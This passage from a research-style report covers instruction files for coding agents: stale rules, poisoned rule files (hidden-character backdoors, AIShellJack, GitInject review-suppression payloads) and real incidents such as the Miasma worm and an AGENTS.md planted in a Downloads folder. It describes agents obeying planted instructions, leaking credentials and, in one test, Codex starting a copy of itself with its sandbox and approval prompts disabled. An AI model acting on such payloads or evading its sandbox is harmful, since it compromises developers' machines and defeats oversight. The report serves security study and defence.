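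However, the sentence gives the code priority even when the file is newer. Suppose a team decides to move from print to logging and writes "Use logging for progress messages" in AGENTS.md on the first day, while all the existing modules still use print. An agent would probably follow that instruction and use logging. If it had also been told to prefer the code, it would probably use print, and every new feature would add to the code that the team has to convert.

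Xu and Wu tested only projects in which they regarded the file as outdated, so the harm during a migration is a prediction. The prediction is fairly safe because the agent would see the same kind of conflict and the same sentence. If the sentence affects the agent equally strongly in both situations, it raises the share of right choices by about 87 percentage points when the file is outdated and lowers it by roughly as much when the file is newer. A user would then benefit only if outdated files cause more than about half of the conflicts.

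Whether they do depends on the kind of rule. Among the dependency rules Ghimire and Damian checked, far more were broken from the start than became broken later, and many seem to describe a plan. In the project that was removing MUI, an agent that followed the existing code might well add MUI components again. For conventions like print and logging, nobody has counted how often the file is the newer source.

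The existing code in Xu and Wu's projects used one convention throughout. In a half-finished migration, some modules use the old convention and others use the new one, so the existing code doesn't show which to follow, and the agent may copy whichever module it happens to open.

A team could add an exception to its own file, such as a statement that the move to logging takes precedence over existing modules. Claude Code and Codex CLI put the personal file and the project file in the same message, so the exception would have the same rank as the sentence. The model might give more weight to the more specific one, but no experiment has tested this. Xu and Wu also suggest that vendors put the precedence rule in the system prompt. Exceptions would then be harder to make, because the system prompt outranks the project's file.

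The request to report conflicts is useful in either situation, since the developer usually knows whether a migration is under way. Xu and Wu tested only the full sentence, so they can't show what the reporting request would do by itself. It would add little for Claude Code, which already reported nearly every conflict, but it might do more for Codex CLI, which almost never did.

### A test command that ran no tests

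An agent can discover that a path is outdated by trying it, which it can't do with an outdated convention. Mehtiyev and colleagues took the three real stale lines from pyflow, aghub and cog and prepared three versions of each project's instruction files, with the line left stale, corrected or removed. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both in Claude Code, then fixed 22 small planted bugs. The researchers ran every combination five to seven times, for a total of 732 runs.

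The table gives the number of runs in which an agent used the old path.

| Outdated line | Line left stale | Line corrected | Line removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command in pyflow | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component in aghub | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of an interface in cog | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

pyflow's AGENTS.md gave "pytest tests/ifds" as the command for one group of tests, but developers had moved those tests to tests/analysis/ifds. Mehtiyev and colleagues describe a typical run by Sonnet on a bug in which one condition was reversed:

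1. Sonnet searched for the faulty code, read it and corrected the condition, just as it did with the other two versions of the file.
2. To check the fix, it ran the documented command and piped the output through tail, a program that shows only the last few lines of a text.
3. Pytest, the testing program, couldn't find the folder. It ran no tests and exited with an error.
4. The tail program had no trouble printing those last lines. By default, the shell reports only whether the final program in such a chain succeeded, so it reported success.
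5. Claude Code therefore didn't mark the call as an error. The printed text did state that no tests had run, and Sonnet needed two more attempts to test its fix.

The check took one call with the corrected line and two with the line removed, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests.

In 64 of the 80 runs with the stale command, at least one call ran no tests, and Claude Code didn't flag any of those calls. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check after the fix ran no tests. Haiku sometimes made the problem worse by adding an option that hides error messages.

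### Why the success rate hides the cost

Agents fixed the bug in 79 of 80 pyflow runs with the stale command, and in the same number when the command was corrected or when it was removed. In four of the eight tasks, Sonnet produced the same fix, character for character, in all 15 runs. A benchmark that scores only the final code would therefore rate the three versions of the file equally.

The difference was in how much work Sonnet did. It averaged 7.8 tool calls per run with the stale command, about a third more than the 5.8 with the corrected one. Haiku's runs varied too much to detect any extra effort, and its average was lower with the stale command. The Sonnet result is exploratory and doesn't hold up after correcting for the number of comparisons. Two extra calls add little to one session, but they may recur in every later session that runs the command.

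The bugs were also easy. Nearly every fix was right the first time, so an empty test run only wasted a call. With harder bugs, an agent that mistook an empty test run for a passing one could deliver a wrong fix. In this experiment, agents later reached the right folder in 130 of the 133 runs that used an old path, typically within two calls.

### Why no agent repaired the file

None of the 732 runs changed an instruction file, and none of the final replies suggested correcting the stale line. The task was to fix a bug, and once an agent had found the right folder, it had no reason to return to the file. Haiku sometimes mentioned other outdated parts of aghub's CLAUDE.md, and often added that it had left the file alone because it wasn't part of the bug. That is reasonable, since few teams would want an agent to edit its own standing instructions without being asked, but developers need to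 be told about the problem before they can fix it.

Agents named the specific outdated path in only 21 of the 133 final replies. Whether they named it depended largely on when they ran into it. If the bug report named the faulty function, Sonnet usually met the outdated command while checking its fix, and it mentioned the missing folder in 17 of 20 replies. If the report was vague, Sonnet met the command earlier, while reproducing the bug, and mentioned the folder in none of 20, possibly because an early obstacle no longer seems worth reporting by the end of a run.

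The transcripts don't make the cause obvious either. Agents mentioned the instruction file before first using an old path in only 2 of the 133 runs, so the wrong command looks like the agent's own guess to someone reading the transcript.

Mehtiyev and colleagues propose that agent programs warn about missing paths when they load an instruction file and treat "no tests ran" as a failure. They also suggest a shell setting that makes a chain of commands fail if any one of them fails. They didn't test these measures, and the shell setting wouldn't help when an agent hides the error message.

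Correcting the outdated line worked better than deleting it, as it did in the experiment with STYLE.md. After the researchers removed the line in aghub, agents still tried the old folder in 20 of 80 runs because they guessed the location from how the code was organised.

### Why conventions nearly always apply and paths only sometimes

A convention applies whenever the agent writes the kind of code it covers. Xu and Wu designed their feature requests so that every run involved several choices covered by conventions. The agent has to pick between two options that both work. For example, print and logging each produce a message, so the agent gets no error that would make it reconsider. The instruction file contains a direct answer about which to use.

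Agents act on a documented path only if the task leads them to it. Every pyflow task ended with running the tests, so agents nearly always used the documented command. None of the cog tasks required the file whose old location the instructions gave, and no agent looked for it. In aghub, whether agents looked in the old folder depended on the bug report. They did so in 39 of 40 runs when the report only mentioned the component descriptors in general, and in 16 of 40 when it named the broken function. Twelve of those 16 were runs by Sonnet, even though the report also gave the right location.

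When a task involved a stale line and offered no other starting point, agents therefore followed the line about as often as they followed outdated conventions. The three lines come from different projects with different tasks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of line from the effects of the project and task. But it suggests that the gap between the 90.1% and the zero for cog is mainly due to how often the work required the line.

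McMillan's compliance rates of 60 to 68% look low beside these results. An agent can forget to add the "@tracked" comment, whereas a progress message has to use either print or logging. McMillan's larger tasks also required the comment about 16 times in one session, and the agent typically first omitted it at the fourth function. On tasks with one or two functions, compliance was 83 to 84%, close to Claude Code's 86.4% in Xu and Wu's experiment. The models also differed, so the comparison is rough.

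The total waste from an outdated path depends on how many sessions reach it and how much each session wastes. Mehtiyev and colleagues measured only the waste per session. They suggest that maintainers with little time check test commands first, because almost every task ends with one. Outdated conventions waste less time during a session, but agents that follow them add code in the old style. Each such addition makes the project less consistent and makes it harder for a person or a program to tell from the code that the rule is out of date.

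## Attack experiments: how often agents obey a poisoned file

In an attack experiment, researchers plant a harmful instruction where an agent will read it, then count how often the agent carries it out. Security researchers call the planted instruction a payload.

### Routes into the file

To poison an instruction file, an attacker only has to change some text that a developer's agent will later load. The simplest way may be to publish a poisoned file, since developers download ready-made rules from forums, public collections and project templates. Karliner (2025) warns in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* that poisoned files can spread through all of these. They also tend to survive when someone forks a repository, which means making their own copy to develop further.

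An attacker can also put the text in a pull request and hope that a reviewer approves it. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) lists insiders, stolen accounts and compromised dependencies (outside packages that a project relies on) as other routes.

An attacker can also poison these files through the agent itself. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) describes how text in a tool's output can tell an agent to edit its own configuration or instruction files. An instruction that would otherwise have affected one conversation then survives a restart. If the developer commits the edited file, the developer is recorded in the history as the author of the edit.

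An agent loads the root instruction file in every session, so the attacker doesn't have to predict what the developer will ask for. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) designed a payload that makes the agent replace a well-known package with the attacker's own whenever a task needs that package. The attacker's code then runs when someone runs the program. They report high success rates across eight agent programs and 13 models.

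Simpler payloads worked less well. Wang and colleagues attribute this to long rule files diluting the payloads. McMillan found no such effect for a harmless rule in files of 25 to 500 lines, so the agents may also have been resisting the payloads.

### Text that reviewers couldn't see

In March 2025, the company Pillar Security published Karliner's article on an early demonstration of this attack, which it called the "Rules File Backdoor". The researchers wrote a rules file that looked harmless on screen but contained instructions in characters that models can read and people can't see. When they asked Cursor for a simple web page, it added a script from an outside site and didn't mention the script in its reply. Copilot did the same, as SC Media also reported. The article doesn't give the number of attempts, so it shows that the attack was possible but not how often it worked.

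Pillar informed Cursor of the risk in February 2025. Cursor replied on March 6 that the risk was the users' responsibility, and did not change its position after Pillar sent more detail. GitHub replied on March 12 that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

The added script was visible in the finished page, which supports GitHub's point. But nobody could have found the cause by reading the rules file, because the hidden characters were also invisible in GitHub's pull request view. On May 1, 2025, GitHub began to show a warning on files that contain hidden text, but this doesn't help against harmful rules written in plain words.

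### AIShellJack: 41% to 84% with every command approved in advance

The first large count came in September 2025 and used visible text. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced AIShellJack, a testing program with 314 payloads covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that attackers have used. The researchers put the payloads into five rule files from a popular collection, paired each file with a suitable open-source project, and asked the editor to rework the project's code according to the rules.

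With Cursor choosing the model automatically, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. On one TypeScript project, the researchers also compared editors and models:

| Editor | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% (the paper gives both) |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
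| Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The same model was much more vulnerable in Cursor than in Copilot, so each rate applies to a particular combination of model and program. Each test ran only once. An attack counted as successful if the agent executed a command that matched the payload's purpose, even if it didn't complete the attack. In a hand check of 339 results, the automatic scoring was right in 99.1% of cases, and 89.6% of the successful attacks had run in full.

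The successful attacks also differ in how much harm they would do. Payloads that only collected information about the computer worked 91.1% of the time, compared with 55.6% for those that sent data to an outside address.

Both editors had permission to run every command without asking. Liu and colleagues argue that many developers work this way, but a developer who reads each command before approving it could stop some of these attacks. They also tested a way around command approval, in which the payload was an instruction to write the harmful command into the project's source code. The agent did so in 277 of 314 runs (88.2%), and the command would then run the next time the developer started the program.

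These models date from mid-2025, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. The finding about framing may last longer. In a smaller test with 20 payloads, Liu and colleagues changed only the text around the harmful task, and the number of successes ranged from 0 to 19.

### The same payload in a pull request and in an instruction file

Many projects have an agent review each pull request automatically. The agent runs in a build pipeline, a series of jobs that a server carries out whenever someone submits a change. In September 2026, *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found about 30,300 files on GitHub that set up such jobs with Claude Code.

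The pipeline fetches the submitted version of the project, including any CLAUDE.md the contributor added. The agent loads that file as the project's instructions before it looks at the change. A stranger can therefore write the instructions for the agent that reviews their code, before any maintainer has accepted anything.

Isbarov and colleagues tested this in real pipelines, on temporary repositories they owned. Their eleven attack scenarios covered agents from four providers. Six scenarios used instruction files to deliver two attacks, each with versions for CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md. One attack told the agent to publish an access credential in its review comment. The other came with a new security module with a deliberate weakness, and told the agent that such code was outside the scope of the review. Claude overlooked the weakness when the instruction file was present, but reported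 it without the file.

Seven of the nine models obeyed both files, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 obeyed neither. The researchers also tested the seven vulnerable models with the same two payloads in the pull request description, which gave 14 comparisons. The payload worked as an instruction file in all 14, but as a description in only four. Since the model, pipeline and payload were the same in each comparison, this is good evidence that loading text as project instructions makes it more dangerous.

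Each attack ran five times, and on GitHub all five runs always gave the same result. But with so few runs, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 43%. The researchers also tried ten rewordings of each payload on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all of them worked as instruction files and failed as descriptions.

The instruction-file attacks on Claude Code also worked in every run on GitLab and Hugging Face. But on Hugging Face, the credential attack worked just as well when it was placed in the description. Isbarov and colleagues suspect that the agent there gives the description and the instruction file equal priority, but they didn't test this.

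Newer models did better in two of the three model families. The exception was Gemini, whose most capable model in the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, obeyed both files.

### Poisoned rules that ask for weaker code

Santos de Moura and colleagues tested a subtler payload. Their instruction files advised agents to leave out defensive checks and presented this as good engineering practice. Claude Code and OpenCode, another agent program, then completed 36 programming tasks in C and C++. OpenCode was run with two models.

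The poisoned files changed the share of secure solutions by between −8 and +6 percentage points, which is within the range of chance. Of 204 pairs of solutions, one written with a poisoned file and one without, 30 had only one secure solution. In 15 of those 30, the secure solution was the one written without the file.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict Xu and Wu's finding that agents followed about 90% of outdated conventions. Xu and Wu measured whether the code followed the file, whereas Santos de Moura and colleagues measured whether one particular input crashed the program. An agent can leave out a check without causing that crash, and can cause the crash without any bad advice. Santos de Moura and colleagues also ran each task only once per version of the file, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

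At least some agents followed the advice. In one case, Claude Code wrote insecure code and explained in its final message that it had added no extra checks because of the instructions in CLAUDE.md. Claude Code named the file in about two thirds of its final messages. The OpenCode models mentioned it almost exclusively in their reasoning, which is separate from the final message to the developer.

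In 18 sessions, the agent described the file as an attack in its reasoning, but it named the file in only four of the final messages. Recognising the attack didn't reliably protect the code either. Compared with the runs without a file, three of the 18 solutions became insecure and two became secure.

### The task matters more than its wording

*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4 to test whether developers can reduce the risk by phrasing their requests carefully. The researchers planted harmful code in build and test files, not in instruction files, and varied the task, the wording of the request and the agent's standing rules.

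| Task | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

The wording of the request had a much smaller effect. Terse, vague requests lowered the success rate by about five percentage points compared with the standard wording. Requests full of typing errors raised it by two points, which could be chance.

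Zhu and colleagues give two conflicting explanations for the effect of terse requests. They say that a vague request makes the agent explore the project more thoroughly and discover the harmful code, but also that the agent does less work and never reaches it. The second explanation fits the data better, because agents didn't warn users more often after terse requests. In one matched pair of runs, the agent ran two test commands after the terse request and six after the standard one.

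The agent's task probably matters less when the payload is in an instruction file, because that file is in the prompt for every task. A poisoned test file does harm only if the agent runs it. In the AIShellJack test with 20 payloads, between 15 and 19 succeeded with each of five different requests, including one to rewrite the README.

Zhu and colleagues also added security rules to the agents' standing instructions, such as a ban on running unverified code. The agents warned users more often, but the attacks didn't clearly become less successful, partly because many warnings came after the harmful code had run.

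### Why position can't separate a legitimate rule from a hostile one

The instruction hierarchy ranks text by how it reaches the model. When the GitInject pipeline loaded a stranger's CLAUDE.md, it put the text where the owner's file would have gone. An attacker's rule to run a script then has the same rank and form as a team's rule to run a different setup script. The commit history might show who wrote each rule, but the agent program doesn't include that history when it loads the file.

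A vendor could give all instruction files lower priority, but agents would then be more likely to disregard the team's genuine rules too. Isbarov and colleagues argue that instruction files don't work unless agents trust them.

The model therefore has to judge a rule by its content. This can work for an order to send passwords to an unknown address, but it works less well for a rule a real team might write, such as one that leaves certain code to another group of reviewers.

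Models also don't reliably keep track of a text's role. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, studied tool results that imitate a message from the user. In one test, the false message asked for an ordinary office task, so the model had no reason to refuse it as harmful. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which the rate was 72.5%. The attacker could insert any characters, some of which real tools might filter out.

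Programs mark the start of each message with special symbols that ordinary text can't contain, so a model could always use them to tell who is speaking. But Edelman and colleagues found that models also rely on writing style and on text that resembles those symbols. When they trained a Qwen model to ignore misleading style, imitated symbols still fooled it most of the time. Training it against imitated symbols didn't protect it against misleading style.

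Cruder imitations succeed less often. *SudoBench* (2026) added false labels to documents, stating that the text came from a verified colleague or that the agent had extra permissions. Across 300 runs with ten models, agents obeyed in 25, and six of the models never obeyed.

The agent program delivers an instruction file as a user message, so a poisoned file doesn't need to imitate the user. Even a model that tracked roles perfectly would have to decide whether to follow it. Edelman and colleagues also found that models carried out harmful tasks from genuine user messages at rates from 28.6% to 66.6%. The tasks involved things like email and calendars, so these figures are only a rough indication of what to expect from instruction files.

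Information about where a text came from can disappear during a session. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) examines agents that summarise long conversations to save space. The summaries have no field for where a statement came from, so a note taken from a README looks the same as one from the user.

Even among texts of equal rank, location affects how often models obey an instruction. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed identical payloads in different files of a project. GPT-5.4 obeyed them 2.6 times as often in a README or to-do file as in code or data files. For a payload that asked for a secret inventory of the project's files, the rate was 19% in code files, 86% in the README and 100% in the user's own prompt. Guo and colleagues didn't test AGENTS.md, but its rate might be closer to the prompt's, since Codex delivers the file as a user message.

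### What an attack rate measures

GPT-5.4 appears in five of these studies, with very different results:

| Study | Where the payload was | How often GPT-5.4 obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Isbarov and colleagues | AGENTS.md in a pull request | 0 of 2 attacks |
| *SudoBench* | a document with a false label | 0 of 30 runs |
| Guo and colleagues | documentation, code and data files | 12.2% |
| Zhu and colleagues | build and test files | 8.6% to 45.5%, depending on the task |
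| Edelman and colleagues | a tool result imitating the user | over 95% |

Readers can't use the table to rank these locations by danger, because the payloads, tasks and agent programs also differed. But it shows that "GPT-5.4 resists prompt injection" and "GPT-5.4 is vulnerable" can each accurately describe an experiment's results.

The choice of model can matter as much. Guo and colleagues tested one fixed set of payloads in coding projects and measured attack success rates of 0% for Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, 0.6% for GPT-5.6 and 67.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Claude models ran in a different agent program from the others, which may account for part of the gap.

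A rate of 0% applies only to the payloads that the researchers tried. In another test by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.4 resisted three standard payloads every time, but payloads from an attack program that the researchers had trained against an older model succeeded in 33.3% of cases. Real attackers may be less skilled than these researchers. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed 43 attacks found on GitHub against five models. Four models never obeyed, and the smallest obeyed eight times.

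Simulated tests can also be wrong. Isbarov and colleagues compared their results with those from AgentDojo, a widely used simulation. AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14 attacks that worked in real pipelines, mostly because it lacked files and credentials that exist on a real server. It also predicted success for 8 of the 55 attacks that failed in real pipelines.

AIShellJack, GitInject and the study by Zhu and colleagues all let the agent act without asking anyone for approval. Their rates therefore don't show how many attacks a developer supervising the agent would notice and stop.

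None of these rates estimates how many real instruction files are poisoned, because the researchers planted every payload themselves. The chance that a randomly chosen session goes wrong is roughly

P(file is poisoned) × P(agent obeys, given a poisoned file)

The experiments measure only how often an attack succeeds once a project has a poisoned file. If one project in 10,000 had such a file, even an attack that succeeded 84% of the time would cause harm in fewer than one session in 10,000.

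A low rate per session can still add up for a team whose file is poisoned. If an agent obeys 5% of the time and sessions are independent, the chance that it obeys at least once in 20 sessions is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. But sessions may not be independent. In GitInject's GitHub runs, each attack either always worked or always failed, and in that case sessions after the first few add little to the team's risk.

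## Reported incidents and vulnerabilities involving planted instructions

Attackers have begun planting material for coding agents outside the laboratory. Security companies reported two clear cases in 2026: a worm that reached several GitHub projects in June, and a single AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer in October. Nobody knows what share of real instruction files are poisoned.

Google Cloud divides the project files that attackers can use into files that execute and files that instruct. A file that executes contains a command, which the developer's tools may run when someone opens the project, starts a debugger or follows the usual setup, even if no model acts on it. A file that instructs contains only prose, which can influence which tools an agent uses, which files it trusts and what it ignores. The prose does harm only if the model follows it, but a search for malicious code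 can miss it because it needs no exploit code.

### A worm that used settings and prose

The Miasma worm, malware that copies itself from victim to victim, used both kinds of file. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* dates the attack to June 3, 2026. One part published 57 malicious packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code, and the other went directly into source repositories.

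An attacker pushed a commit to mantine-datatable, a component for showing tables on web pages, and to four related repositories. The commit added a 4.3 MB program and set up five developer tools, including Claude Code, to run it automatically. It was titled "chore: update dependencies", although it didn't update any, and the title was followed by a tag that tells automated checks to skip the commit.

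Most of these triggers were settings. Some agents ran the program through a hook at the start of a session, the VS Code editor ran it when someone opened the folder, and an altered test command ran it along with the tests. In Cursor, the trigger was a written instruction for the agent to run a setup script. Once running, the program collected credentials and used stolen access tokens to push itself into more repositories.

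Hooks don't depend on the model, which is why Anthropic recommends them to users and also why they are useful to attackers. Even a model that refuses every malicious instruction can't stop a command that runs before the model has read anything. The attack rates from the previous section therefore apply only to the Cursor part of this attack.

The package and repository counts show how widely the attacker planted the worm, but not how many developers lost credentials or which of the five tools ran the program in each case.

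### An AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder

The October case is the best-documented attack that used only prose. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, written by Gal Weizman and Omer Samet and published on October 22, 2026, begins with an alert that a coding agent on a customer's computer was trying to install function-color, an npm package that researchers already knew was malicious. Forever Security's monitoring product blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran.

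The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was working. The file was about 13 KB long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. A section near the end presented the installation as tool setup to be done before starting the user's task.

The file contained an instruction for Codex to add a tool server to its settings. Tool servers are small programs that give an agent extra abilities. Codex starts them automatically, and the command for starting this one installed the package. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, adds that the command ran through a macOS program for launching jobs, which according to Forever Security kept the installation outside Codex's control.

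It's unclear how much damage the package would have done. David describes function-color as part of a campaign that delivers malware to Windows systems, but the planted file used a launcher that exists only on macOS. The attacker may have combined an old package with a new way of delivering it without checking that the two worked together. Forever Security nevertheless advises treating any computer with function-color installed as compromised.

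Some coverage does not clearly distinguish the attempted attack from the later tests. According to the summary of *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026), a planted file tricked Codex into installing malware. That happened in Forever Security's laboratory, where researchers completed the attack. On the customer's computer, the agent followed the file but the installation failed.

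### How the file might have arrived

Nobody knows how the file got into the folder. Forever Security suspects it came from a web page, because a page can save a file to Downloads without a click and can choose the file's name and contents. The researchers built such a page to demonstrate this. David reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried the page and received a harmless AGENTS.md. Chrome, Edge and Firefox showed a notification but saved downloads without asking, while Brave asked for approval first.

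These tests show that someone could use this route, but not that anyone used it against this customer. An archive the customer unpacked or a chat attachment could have put the same file in the same place.

A file in Downloads also has no effect until someone starts an agent there. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a folder it trusts, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), but Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked in it. Weizman told BleepingComputer that people start agents there to tidy the folder or work on something they have just downloaded.

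Outside a repository, Codex looks for an AGENTS.md only in the current folder. Claude Code also searches the folders above it, as KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out, so a planted AGENTS.md in Downloads can affect a session in any subfolder, even if the developer has a personal CLAUDE.md. Since Anthropic added support for AGENTS.md, attackers can use a file with that name against Claude Code as well as Codex.

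Forever Security reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. The customers are presumably companies, so a company could be counted even if only one employee did this once. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) gives a more concrete figure from the same firm, more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started in Downloads, but not the total number of sessions.

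The post's executive summary goes further and describes every employee who uses both a coding agent and a browser as exposed. That is too broad, because someone who starts agents only in project folders elsewhere would never load the file.

### What Codex and Claude Code did in the firm's tests

Weizman and Samet then ran the attack in an isolated virtual machine. For Codex, they used the attacker's own file. For Claude Code, they wrote their own CLAUDE.md, with an instruction to send the agent's traffic through a supposed company gateway. They never found a file like that on a customer's computer.

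| Agent | What the agent did | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | ran the program that the file specified | over 90% |
| Claude Code | changed its settings so that requests went to the researchers' server | about half |
| Claude Code | ran the researchers' commands in the same session | about a fifth |

Most of the Codex tests replaced the real package with a harmless program that opened a calculator. David reports that the researchers ran the real package only once. If the command showed that the program would only open a calculator, Codex had less reason to refuse, so it might run the real package less often.

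Codex's sandbox, which limits what its commands can reach, also blocked access to the network, so Codex started a second copy of itself with the sandbox and the approval prompts switched off. KIberblick quotes Forever Security as stating that the model itself wrote the option that switched these off, while David writes that the file told Codex to use it. If the model supplied the option, a search of the file for dangerous options would find nothing.

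Changing Claude Code's settings didn't require any malware. After the change, Claude Code's next requests sent the user's login token to the researchers' server. When the researchers tried the token on Anthropic's real service, it accepted them as the user. Their server could also answer in place of the model in the next session and send commands for the agent to run.

Reports disagree about what "about half" refers to. KIberblick and David apply it to the changed settings and the leaked token, while *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* applies it to running commands through the false server. Both readings may be roughly right, because once the settings have changed, the server can send commands when the next session starts.

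Forever Security found Claude Code harder to fool than Codex, but the tests can't show how much harder because the two agents received different files that asked for different things, and AIShellJack showed that a payload's framing can matter a great deal. KIberblick credits Claude Code's approval prompt with stopping the attack in half of the tests. Claude also often refused to make the change, so some of that protection came from the model and would remain if a user turned the prompts off.

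Forever Security concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. That is a fair description of the model's behaviour, but the vendors could change which folders count as trusted and whether an agent can start an unrestricted copy of itself. Both companies advise users to start agents in the project's own folder. Neither had responded publicly to the research by November 2.

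### Changes that outlast the instruction file

In both attacks, the planted instructions have to work only once. The Downloads attack changes a settings file that applies to the whole computer, so every later Codex session starts the attacker's tool server, whatever the project. Deleting the AGENTS.md doesn't undo this. A stolen login token also keeps working until someone replaces it.

Even a low rate of obedience is dangerous when a planted instruction can have lasting effects. If an agent obeys a poisoned file in 5% of sessions and the file affects only the current session, the other 95% are safe. But if the file contains an instruction to change the settings permanently, every session after the first success is compromised, including those in which the agent would have refused.

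It also makes the cause harder to find. A developer who notices a problem in an unrelated project a month later will probably check that project's instruction file, which is clean. The evidence is an unfamiliar tool server or a changed server address in the agent's own settings.

NVIDIA's security testers found that a malicious dependency could add instructions for Codex to AGENTS.md. NVIDIA notes that the attacker can already run code on the machine, which makes the weakness look minor, but the instructions could remain after the developer removes the package. Any code that Codex writes because of them would look like part of the developer's own work.

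### Weaknesses in what agents load or run for a project

Some vulnerabilities don't involve any prose. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* reports one that the company Manifold Security found in how agents use Git. Many agents run Git in the background to check a project's state before the user has given them a task. Git then reads the project's local settings, which can name a program for it to run. An attacker who controls those settings can run a program on the developer's computer just by getting the developer to start an agent in that project.

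Downloading a project from GitHub in the normal way doesn't copy these local settings, so the attacker has to deliver the folder as files, such as in a zip archive or on a shared drive. Consultants and their clients often exchange projects this way. Manifold Security recommends inspecting the settings before starting an agent, and asks vendors to override the dangerous ones in their background calls. The vendors' fix would be more reliable, because few developers look at the settings file.

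A vendor can fix a setting of this kind by having the program ignore it, since the user loses nothing they wanted. Instructions written in prose are harder to deal with. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a demonstration on June 25, 2026, for which Mozilla's 0DIN team prepared a repository with no obvious malicious code. Claude Code followed what looked like routine setup steps, fetched a harmful command from outside the repository and ran it, which gave the team remote access to the machine. A vendor can't just block setup steps, because people use agents to install projects.

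Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute asked agents to check an untrusted open-source project for security problems, and showed that an attacker who controls the project can run code through the agent inspecting it. GitInject showed that agents reviewing strangers' pull requests face the same difficulty, because they also have to read hostile text to do their job.

### Dead links that an attacker can claim

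A line can become dangerous even if nobody edits the file. Many websites publish an llms.txt, a file that describes the site for language models. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) covers a study of 8,265 such files. Researchers found that 120 of them, each on a different site, named at least one software package or web domain that nobody had registered.

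Anyone could register those names. The researchers registered a few and published packages that only contacted the researchers' server. The first contact came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The server also received a record of which program had started each installation. These programs included coding agents such as Claude and Codex.

The 120 files are 1.5% of the total. The share of affected sites is somewhat higher, because many sites had two files, but it can't exceed about 3%. These figures measure openings for an attack and don't show how many attacks took place. Agents don't load llms.txt automatically at the start of a session, so the rate may differ for AGENTS.md.

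Instruction files contain the same kind of mistake, though, since many of the wrong paths that Ghimire and Damian found had never been right. A wrong path usually just wastes a few tool calls, but if a file names a package that doesn't exist, a stranger can register that name in a public registry. The usual distinction between stale and poisoned files doesn't apply here, because the author wrote the line in good faith and the attacker never touched it. Checking who wrote the line would reveal nothing suspicious. Before the attacker registered the name, someone could have caught the mistake by checking whether the package existed.

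Attackers also publish misleading documents and wait for agents to find them. Island describes a campaign called FakeGit that used copied projects, convincing READMEs and malicious archives to install a program that steals credentials. In Island's tests, Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT brought up the campaign's repositories without being given a link. An agent could pass the README's installation instructions on to its user, who would have more reason to trust them than if a stranger had sent them.

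### How much a case report can prove

The Downloads file is a single confirmed case, which is enough to show that attackers use instruction files outside repositories. Parts of the account have outside support. BleepingComputer tested the demonstration page, and David found that the npm registry had replaced function-color with a security placeholder. Forever Security is the only source for the customer, the alert and the file's presence in the folder. As KIberblick notes, the firm sells monitoring for AI agents, so the post is also advertising.

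Much of this evidence comes from security companies, which have the access needed to find attacks but also profit from concern about them. The AI Now Institute sells no security product, though it argues that governments should reconsider using coding agents in national security. Its demonstration supports the same basic finding as the companies' demonstrations, so commercial interest is unlikely to have produced that finding, though it could easily have affected how common the companies make the danger sound.

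Calculating a rate from Forever Security's case would require knowing how many computers the firm watched and for how long. Even with those figures, the estimate would have a wide range. For example, if the firm had found one planted file among 200 customers, the 95% confidence interval for the share of affected companies would run from about 1 in 7,900 to 1 in 36.

Monitoring also misses cases. This alert came because function-color was already on lists of malicious packages. If the same AGENTS.md had named a package nobody had yet reported, there might have been no alert. One detected file is therefore not enough to estimate how many went undetected, and there may be none.

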